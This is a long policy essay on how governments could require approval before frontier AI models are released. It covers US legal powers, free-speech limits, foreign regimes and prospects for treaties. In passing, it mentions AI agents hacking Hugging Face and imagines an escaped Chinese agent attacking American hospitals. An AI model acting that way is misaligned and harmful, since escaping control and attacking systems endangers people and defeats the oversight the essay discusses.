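Senators had been discussing similar powers since September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an AI safety framework that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

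Republicans have helped to write bills that would let the government stop a release, whereas the main slowdown bill comes from Sanders and Casar, two of the most left-wing members of Congress. This is some of the best evidence that authorisation is more feasible, but it shows only that more legislators will sponsor it. Unfinished bills lapse in January, and Huamani reports that most Republicans have followed Trump in resisting regulation. If Trump vetoed a bill, it would need two-thirds of both houses to become law.

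Britain's experience is another reason for caution, because it shows that even a popular policy promised in a manifesto can wait a long time for a government to prioritise it. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and Labour won the election. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that the government should now keep that promise and make testing before deployment mandatory. He cites polls in which up to 89% of the public wanted an independent AI regulator and voters of every party supported stronger laws. Yet testing was still voluntary in August 2026, two years after the election.

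### Stepping stone or substitute

If an authorisation law passed, it could make a slowdown easier to adopt later, or it could satisfy the people who would otherwise have demanded one. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. Support for banning new local data centres fell from 57% to 38% once voters could choose data centres with safeguards on AI. Many people who say they want a ban apparently want some protection and would accept less than a ban. They might feel protected by a law on releases even if the worst dangers were inside companies.

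Something like this happened with nuclear weapons in 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty reduced the fallout that had frightened the public, and protests against testing faded. But the governments went on testing underground for decades, and a treaty banning all tests, which countries began signing in 1996, is still not in force. A law that covers only the public part of AI development could have the same effect.

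American drug regulation began with weak laws that Congress later strengthened. A 1906 law dealt mainly with labels and adulteration. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. They could sell the drug if the agency didn't object in time. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress required companies to get the agency's approval before selling a new drug and to provide evidence that it worked. The early laws had created an agency and expertise that legislators could build on, but the process took 56 years, and Congress acted only after people had died.

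Authorisation may also be a stepping stone to a slowdown because it builds government expertise. An agency that had reviewed 30 models would be much better placed to enforce a slowdown than one that had reviewed none. Winter and Bullock warn that governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, so they can't wait until the need is obvious. NYU Stern argues that the executive order, despite its disclaimer, laid the groundwork for a mandatory system by creating a government test of when a model has become dangerous. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI's findings would inform decisions about the pace of development.

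The demands on developers have grown during 2026. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group already thought it too weak, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. The White House's September accord gave the government no role in oversight, but by December a White House body called the SI Force had given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These changes suggest that accepting modest rules has not ended the pressure for stronger ones. They don't prove that the modest rules led to the stronger ones, because alarming incidents continued throughout the year and could explain both.

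Many campaigners for tougher rules don't seem worried that authorisation would become a substitute for them. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, also signed the September letter asking the Senate for standards and testing. The signers of the September letter called their requests a minimum. They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones, which is the clearest way an authorisation law could block tougher rules. The original FRONTIER Act contained such limits on the states.

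Whether authorisation leads to a slowdown therefore depends largely on how legislators write the law. Winter and Bullock note that regulatory systems are hard to change once they exist. If Congress meant authorisation as a first step, it could put the next step in the same statute. For example, the statute could require developers to report what share of their research is led by AI, and give inspectors access to internal models once that share passed a set level. Companies would probably resist such a clause more than a simple release review, so the version most likely to lead to a slowdown would also be harder to pass.

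## What one government can do alone

Until Congress passes an authorisation law, American officials who want to hold back a model must rely on older statutes that are poorly suited to the purpose. A new law could fix most of their defects. But even a well-written one would bind only the people and companies that American officials can reach, and some developers of strong models are in China.

### Powers the US government already has

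In 2026, export control law came closest to giving the US government power over the release of AI models. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department's rules also treat sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". The department can impose the licence requirement on a single company immediately through an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that new regulations normally need. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the June letter to Anthropic was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

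Such an order might cover a model's weights, its answers or any use of it. The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so controlling them mainly affects foreign employees. Just Security points out that a foreign adversary can benefit from a model's answers without possessing its weights. Some answers might count as "information necessary" to develop something the rules already control, such as software for cyberattacks. The June letter, however, named whole models and no particular kind of answer.

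Using a hosted model is probably not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the claim that it is one "a considerable stretch". A user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. Commerce decided in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce's best reply is probably distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. But the rules exempt a program's machine-readable code from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law doesn't cover it.

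Three days after the order, Rozenshtein found its legal basis plausible. The next day Bloomberg published the letter, which showed that Commerce had relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, although the order covered nearly all foreigners. On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing that no statute the government could plausibly cite authorised the order, according to War on the Rocks. The government lifted the controls a week later, which made a ruling on that argument less likely.

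Even if the order was lawful, export controls are a poor substitute for authorisation because they restrict only foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. A company with reliable checks could obey a similar order and keep selling to Americans, including criminals. Export controls also require little outside review. The 2018 act exempts most export decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and that the law did not require them to.

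The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) also lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so a president could probably use the act to cut off particular countries or companies from a hosted model. The act gives no power over an American company's sale to an American customer. The Berman Amendment also stops presidents from using the act to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

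In February the Supreme Court made broad readings of the act riskier when it struck down Trump's IEEPA tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The majority reasoned that if Congress had meant to grant the "distinct and extraordinary power to impose tariffs", it would have done so expressly, according to *Learning Resources v. Trump and Trump v. V.O.S. Selections*, a summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, which had filed a brief against the tariffs. Presidents can still block foreign transactions, which the act does mention, but a president who claimed that the act also allowed the licensing of every frontier model would face the same objection. It is unclear how far the reasoning extends, because the justices wrote at least six separate opinions. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, some of them may have found a wider principle that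 a president can't take over a power that belongs to Congress merely because foreign affairs are involved.

The last candidate is the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the president direct industry for national defence. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of Claude. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government can use the act to put its own orders first, which is routine, or to "allocate" goods and services on conditions the president thinks necessary. A government lawyer might argue that restricting GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved organisations was an allocation. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, and they used it to get scarce supplies to the people who needed them. Using it to keep a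 product from almost everybody would be new, and courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers on the basis of vague wording.

Title VII of the same act allows the government to collect information from companies, and President Biden relied on it for his 2023 reporting rule. A Lawfare article describes Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions meant to help administer the act, and as a weak basis for governing frontier models. Officials might use it to learn what a model can do, but it would not let them refuse a release. The act also needs regular renewal. When Rozenshtein wrote, Congress had last extended it to September 2026. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a revised version that a House committee had approved 41–0 in April. The government was still using the act in October, for fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use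 the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

A government can threaten a company effectively even with weak legal powers, because the company has to decide within days whether to comply, while a court may take months to decide whether it had to. Rozenshtein suspects that Hegseth's threat was meant to create this uncertainty, which also gave OpenAI a reason to give way in June.

### Free speech and fair procedure

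The First Amendment would limit an authorisation law under any statute. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether a model is speech. Mark and Scher (2025), who support restricting dangerous AI, examine the question in their legal study *Governing AI R&D*. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model as the users' own speech.

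The closest precedent is a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a licence to export encryption software he had written. A federal appeals court agreed that his source code was protected speech, partly because researchers used it to exchange ideas, but did not extend that protection to object code, the version that only a machine reads. Model weights look more like object code. The case never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind other courts.

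If models are protected as speech, a licence requirement is a "prior restraint", a rule that stops speech before anyone hears it. Courts tolerate such licensing if the law sets clear standards, requires a prompt decision, allows an appeal to a judge and makes the government justify a refusal. The last condition would reverse the burden of proof used for medicines and aircraft, so a model with ambiguous test results would probably go on sale.

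The government could avoid some of these conditions by showing that its rule does not depend on the content of a model's output. A limit on a model's ability to break into computers might pass as neutral. A rule against explaining how to make a virus concerns content, so the government would have to show that the rule was narrow and served a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from teaching terrorist groups even peaceful skills, without proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher consider loss of control a harder case because judges may find it too speculative.

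Open-weight models raise the issue most directly, since releasing one means publishing a file. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Court's recent decisions have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that courts will give AI models strong protection, though the question is unsettled. That seems sensible, since developers also want clear standards, quick decisions and appeals for commercial reasons. Congress would concede little by writing these into the law, except that the government would bear the burden of proof.

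Mark and Scher see due process as a minor obstacle, provided the law specifies what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company whose model is already on sale has a stronger claim to a hearing than one still waiting for a first decision. Anthropic got no hearing before it had to withdraw Fable 5. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes, which could become a significant barrier to AI regulation, according to another Lawfare article. It is unclear, though, whether this requirement covers intellectual property.

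### What a new statute would change

The TikTok dispute illustrates how much a specific statute can help. In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban the Chinese-owned app under IEEPA, largely because of the Berman Amendment. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required TikTok's owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law in January 2025, despite a free-speech challenge.

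An authorisation statute could likewise cover sales to Americans, specify that hosted access counts as a release, and set the standard, deadline and appeal that the June order lacked. It could also create a regulator with some independence from the White House. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test and license models. A statute could not override the First Amendment, and it would not give American officials power over a laboratory in Beijing.

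### Reaching developers abroad

The US government's strongest influence abroad comes from its control of companies at home. It can fine Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI and prosecute their managers. It can also order the companies to switch off a model, and customers in every other country then lose the model too. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) applies the political scientists' term "chokepoint" to this kind of power, which comes from controlling something others need and can't easily get elsewhere.

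Access to the American market is the next strongest source of leverage. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that every developer, foreign or domestic, should have to follow American safety rules to sell in the United States. The government acted on similar grounds in 2024, when the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans. A Chinese company with many paying American customers would have good reason to submit its models for review, but a company with no American revenue would have nothing to lose by refusing.

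Control of chips and cloud computing affects even developers that never sell to Americans. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and applies its rules to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. These controls are an imprecise way to enforce authorisation, because they can make all of a laboratory's future models slower and more expensive to build but can't stop the release of a model that already exists. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, which is one reason the House voted to extend export controls to remote access. A second article in Just Security accepts that such controls may gain time but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI.

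Persuading other governments is the weakest option. In 2023, under pressure from Washington, the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of the essential chipmaking machines their companies make. That took months of negotiation, and both governments had to accept losses for those companies. Allies might also agree to keep an unapproved model off their markets, but they will be less willing if the United States has recently cut off their citizens' access to AI models without warning.

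One risk of using these levers is that people and business may move elsewhere. A large developer could not easily leave the United States, where it has its data centres, investors and best customers, but its researchers could leave more easily. The June order barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the two models, and Rozenshtein warns that controls of this kind would make it very hard for American companies to recruit from abroad. Foreign customers can leave too. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises in *License to Model* (2026) that businesses may lose access to the most advanced American AI tools, on which some of their essential work may depend. A cautious company would keep a Chinese or European alternative ready. Officials therefore have to worry about controlling too much as well as too little, and CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* rates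 the consequences of the two mistakes as equally serious.

Other governments can also retaliate. When Trump raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which manufacturers need for products from cars to missiles. It could restrict them again if Washington punished a Chinese AI company. In July 2026 the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling American models, and the Treasury threatened sanctions. American companies objected. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that 77 companies and organisations signed a letter asking the government to avoid broad or premature restrictions on open-weight models.

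### A Chinese model that matches a withheld one

Suppose an American company finishes a model that can break into well-protected computers, and the US government forbids its release. Some months later, a Chinese laboratory publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The ban provides most of its benefit before the Chinese release.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July, discussed in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), makes the example realistic. ComplexDiscovery described the model as matching top American systems. Britain's AI Security Institute was more cautious. In a report last summer, summarised by Lawfare, it put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, that is about 5 to 8 points. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this is also a fair estimate of the gap between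 available American and Chinese models. The gap may be wider if unreleased American models are counted, and it may have grown since the summer because the best American model in November was above the earlier trend.

On the institute's estimate, the Chinese model would appear between May and August. If H is the length of the American hold and L is the Chinese lag, the hold keeps the capability from the public for whichever is shorter:

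protected time = min(H, L)

| Length of hold | Months before an equal open model appears | Months after it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 0 |
| 6 months | 4 to 6 | 0 to 2 |
| 12 months | 4 to 7 | 5 to 8 |

During the protected months, software makers can use the American model to find and repair flaws. Officials also learn what the Chinese model will probably be able to do, and can warn hospitals and power companies. The hold may also lengthen the lag, because Chinese laboratories need access to a model to distil it. Nobody outside these laboratories knows how much of their progress depends on distillation, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

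Once the Chinese weights are public, attackers no longer need the American model, so keeping it off the market would mainly hurt its developer and the defenders who could have used it. Withholding it might still be worthwhile if the two models were equal overall but the American one was much better at something especially dangerous, such as designing viruses. Otherwise officials would do better to allow a guarded release, preferably before the Chinese model arrives.

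The US government could also ban the Chinese weights. MacCarthy thinks a ban could work tolerably well because most people get open models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. MacCarthy also quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that copies spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop legitimate American users while bad actors abroad downloaded the model anyway. Both are partly right, because a ban would make casual misuse harder but would not stop a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang with its own computers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly concludes that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

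The Chinese government could have prevented the publication with a single order. It has promoted AI as a good that all humanity should share, but an article in Lawfare notes that this policy becomes more dangerous as models improve. The article predicts that open-weight models will soon be capable of the kind of hacking that OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. Chinese companies and agencies would be targets too, so Beijing has its own reasons to reconsider the policy.

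### Deciding for everyone else

The June controls show that one government can decide whether people in other countries have access to a model. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and within hours people in every country had lost both models. A Spanish hospital that used Fable 5 to check its software would have lost it without any Spanish official deciding it should.

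American export law gives foreign governments no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal in such a decision. A foreign customer might persuade an American judge that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but the judge would not consider whether the order was fair to a country such as Spain. The companies' duties are also uncertain. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that developers think the rules should focus on users, because the technology stays in the United States, while officials increasingly see access itself as a transfer of a strategic asset.

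There is a case for letting the developer's home government decide. It can inspect the company, and a model too dangerous for Americans is probably too dangerous for everybody. Many countries could not inspect and test models themselves, and they get the benefit of American testing for free. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a mainly Chinese writing group, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how AI is deployed.

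But American officials will put American interests first. When they began to relax the June controls, they restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations four days before they lifted the controls for everyone else, so foreign defenders waited longer. Other governments also have reason to be suspicious of the NSA's role. The agency decides which models the American framework covers, but it also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign computers, and a model that Washington withholds from the world could be very useful for that.

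The United States could keep the decision and still reduce the unfairness by warning allied governments before it cuts off a model and letting foreign hospitals and banks join early previews. But as Conner noted, it is unclear whether the August framework lets American companies share models with foreign governments.

### What other governments can stop

Several other governments have rules on frontier models, but few can hold one back before release.

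| Authority | Must the developer wait for approval? | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Not by law | Only with borrowed powers, such as export controls |
| European Union | No | Yes, within the EU |
| China | Yes, for services to the mainland public | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | No specific power |
| California | No | No, but the state can seek penalties |
| New York | No | No, but the state can seek penalties |

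The EU has the strongest powers among the Western governments. Under its AI Act, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations must normally notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, and must assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, require safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. But developers do not have to wait for a decision before releasing a model, so the Commission has to act quickly if it wants to prevent a launch.

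China comes closest to pre-release authorisation. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for public generative AI services that could influence opinion, and a company may not launch such a service until the internet regulator has registered it. The tests mostly cover political and other forbidden content rather than the dangers that worry other countries. The rules exempt services that are not available to the public in mainland China, so they do not clearly cover weights that a Chinese laboratory publishes for foreigners.

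Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced testing bodies, but the country has no specific power to make developers submit their models. When Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 in September, the institute could only ask again.

California and New York rely on disclosure. A developer covered by California's law must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it releases the model, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

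A state could try to go further and require approval for any model offered to its residents. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. A developer facing a similar AI law would have to block the state's residents or meet its standard everywhere. The federal government would probably resist. An essay in the Harvard Law Review describes a coordinated effort by the executive branch to get courts and agencies to disable state AI laws without waiting for Congress.

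### Several approvals for one model

If more governments adopt authorisation, a developer that wants to launch everywhere on the same day will have to wait for the slowest one. If three authorities take 30, 45 and 60 days, the developer will wait 60 days when they review the model at the same time and 135 when they review it one after another. More authorities also mean more chances of refusal. If each refuses one model in 20 and they decide independently, about 14% of models will fail at least one review (1 − 0.95³). The true figure would probably be somewhat lower because the authorities would often see the same evidence and agree.

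A developer could instead launch wherever it had approval. If the EU refused an American company's hosted model, the company could still sell it in Japan and Brazil. If the United States refused the model, American law could also bar the company from selling it abroad. The home government's decision therefore matters most for hosted models, while the most permissive government's decision matters most for open weights, because a file published legally in one country is soon available in all the others.

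Governments may also give a company conflicting orders. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, while an American export order may forbid the company to let foreigners use it. Anthropic narrowly avoided a similar conflict in June. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, and three days after the launch the American order also covered the institute's foreign staff. If British law had required Anthropic to let the institute continue testing, the company could not have obeyed both governments.

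## Why binding international authority is unlikely soon

A binding international authority is a body whose decisions states and companies must obey even when they disagree. If the American and British governments both answered to such a body, it could settle a conflict like the one Anthropic narrowly avoided in June. No such authority exists for AI. Governments cooperate in weaker ways, and researchers have proposed several stronger arrangements.

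### Forms of international authority

The weakest form is shared testing, in which governments exchange methods and results but each decides for itself how to respond. Government testing bodies already do this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In 2024, when the network had a different name, Belfield listed the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU among its founders, but not China.

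Common standards go further, because governments agree on what to test for and what counts as a dangerous result. But a standard is not binding until a country writes it into its own law.

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's approval of a model instead of repeating the review. American and European aviation regulators largely do this for aircraft. It works only if each country has an approval process for the others to recognise, and American law doesn't yet provide one for AI.

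*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stronger arrangement based on trade. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies or models. To be certified, a country would need AI rules and a regulator that met agreed minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. One of the paper's models is the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' laws against money laundering and publicly lists those that fall short. The task force cannot force countries to comply, but banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with a listed country.

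Sanctions often fail because each country hopes others will bear the cost of enforcing them. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with uncertified countries could lose its own certificate. National regulators, rather than foreign inspectors, would inspect AI companies, and the international organisation would monitor companies directly only in countries that asked for help. The scheme would exempt military AI.

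The import ban would be hard to enforce, since a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. It would work better against AI services and software. The scheme also depends on the largest economies joining, because few countries could afford to boycott both the United States and China.

A treaty with inspection would let foreign or international officials check compliance for themselves. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. It would start with joint testing of models, then move to agreed safeguards, and eventually trial inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also help countries share in the technology's benefits. A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar exports of the most advanced chips to any country whose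 AI rules the agency had not certified. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would check a random sample.

Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This concentration gives the countries that control the chips a lot of power over those that need them, but less over China, which is building its own chip industry.

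The strongest form of international authority is an agency that can itself refuse a release. The European Commission has a similar power over many new medicines, deciding for all EU member states whether companies may sell them, but those states also share courts and a parliament. The closest worldwide example is probably the International Seabed Authority, which decides who may mine the deep seabed outside national waters. The United States never joined it, and in 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining there under American law.

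| Form | What Washington would have to accept | What Beijing would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testing | Showing foreign officials some methods and results | The same |
| Common standards | Agreeing with other countries on criteria it now keeps secret | Testing for cyber and biological dangers as well as political content |
| Mutual recognition | An authorisation law, and trust in foreign reviewers | Trust in foreign reviewers |
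| Certification with trade limits | Outside judgement of its AI laws, and a duty to sanction countries that fail | The same, with the added risk of losing access to foreign chips |
| Treaty with inspection | Foreign inspectors in American companies and data centres | Foreign inspectors in Chinese companies and data centres |
| Agency that can refuse a release | A foreign veto over its most valuable technology | The same |

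### Why a treaty or a world regulator is unlikely soon

Skeptics argue that an inspection treaty or an agency with a veto is unlikely soon because leading states will not give up control of something so valuable, they distrust each other, inspections would expose secrets, and treaties take years.

American officials have been open about how much they value their country's lead in AI. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In November, just after returning from a summit in China, he said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

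History suggests that such a country would give up control only on terms its rival would reject. In 1946 the United States, the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed an international authority that would own or license all potentially dangerous atomic work. It offered to give up its bombs once the controls were in place, and wanted no country to be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and would not give up its veto, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb.

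AI may be even harder to give up than nuclear weapons because it has so many civilian uses. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) argues that restraint on nuclear weapons meant most countries had to forgo only a means of mass destruction, whereas restraint on AI would mean forgoing better cancer diagnosis, new drugs and higher crop yields, and doctors and farmers would object. This is a strong argument against a long slowdown, but a weaker one against a review that delays each model by a month, because doctors and farmers would still get the model afterwards.

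States have accepted limits on valuable weapons when their rivals accepted the same limits. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles but kept thousands of them. The claim that leading states won't give up control is therefore a stronger objection to an agency that could overrule them than to equal limits that each government enforces at home.

Plenty of evidence points to distrust between the United States and China. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected these measures to test a fragile détente. Koonin adds that inspections would be lopsided, since outsiders could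 see whether an open democracy was complying but could not be sure about an authoritarian state. The best reply is that enemies need inspections more than friends do, and American and Soviet leaders signed their arms treaties while aiming missiles at each other.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle to limiting AI than it was to limiting missiles. An inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one. But to find out whether an experiment breaks a limit on AI capabilities, an inspector may have to read the code, which a rival would like to steal. Engineers are working on ways to monitor chips without revealing what they compute. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers, Choussat and Khoja (2026) report the sceptics' view that these methods could not yet withstand a determined government, but think an agreement could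 do without them.

### How long treaties take

The dates of earlier treaties support the claim that treaties take years, but with some important exceptions.

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Countries began signing | In force | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | 5 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1993 | 1997 | 17 years |
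| Partial nuclear test ban | 1958 | 1963 | 1963 | 5 years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1986 | 1987 | 1989 | 2 years |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | 1986 | 1986 | 1986 | Under 1 year |

If formal talks on AI began in January 2027 and went as fast as those on non-proliferation, a treaty would take effect in about 2032. At the pace of the chemical weapons talks, it would take effect in 2044. Frontier models have been improving by about 14 points a year on Epoch's index. At that rate, they would gain about 70 points in even five years, so negotiators would be writing rules for models that did not yet exist.

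Countries also gave up less under the slow treaties than the treaties' names suggest. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, while the other members promised not to build any and accepted inspections. China, one of the five, did not join until 1992. An AI treaty on the same terms would let the United States and China continue developing frontier models while other countries stopped.

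The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to the great powers, and international inspectors visit American and Chinese chemical plants. Any member can also demand a surprise inspection of another member, but in the treaty's first 25 years none did. The American law that implements the treaty allows the president to refuse such an inspection on national security grounds.

The agreements that countries reached quickly required less of them or cost them less. The Montreal Protocol made countries phase out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Only a few companies made most of these chemicals, and substitutes were being developed. Members also agreed to stop trading the chemicals with countries that didn't join, much as Trager and colleagues propose for AI. The protocol suggests that countries can keep their promises when the costs are low enough, whereas Koonin uses climate agreements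 to argue that they abandon promises once the costs become visible.

Trager and colleagues were more optimistic about timing than these dates justify. They thought states could agree on the structure of their proposed organisation within six months of a summit and leave the standards for later. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take "years or decades" to build.

A crisis could speed up international agreement. Choussat and Khoja argue that mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism or rogue agents would hurt both the United States and China, so political support for a joint slowdown could appear rapidly. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 is a good test of this idea. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days while radiation spread over Europe. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty requiring countries to report such accidents quickly, and it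 took effect that October. But the broader reactor safety rules they agreed on in 1994 relied on countries reviewing each other's reports and gave no international agency the power to close a dangerous reactor.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led within a year to a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow and to the partial nuclear test ban. Both were useful, but neither gave an outside body authority over a superpower. An AI disaster would probably lead to a duty to report incidents, and perhaps a ban on one dangerous practice, long before it led to a world regulator.

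### Diplomacy in 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials thought Washington could learn about China's progress and weaknesses from these talks, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the first dialogue had taken place by 24 September, when Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at home.

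During Xi's visit to Washington that week, China and the US agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next round due in November, and to have a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a dispatch from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

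In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes this remark and reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Testing before release is the subject most relevant to authorisation, but an exchange of methods would not require either country to get the other's consent before releasing a model.

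The incident channel is also vague so far. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Suppose a Chinese company discovered that one of its agents had escaped and was hacking American hospitals. A warning within an hour could save lives, but Chinese officials might fear that the Americans would treat it as an admission of an attack. The two governments therefore need to agree in advance how to respond.

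Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" without specifying what they were. Bessent gave CNBC a narrower account, saying they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement is valuable if both armies comply, but it doesn't limit which models companies may build or sell. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

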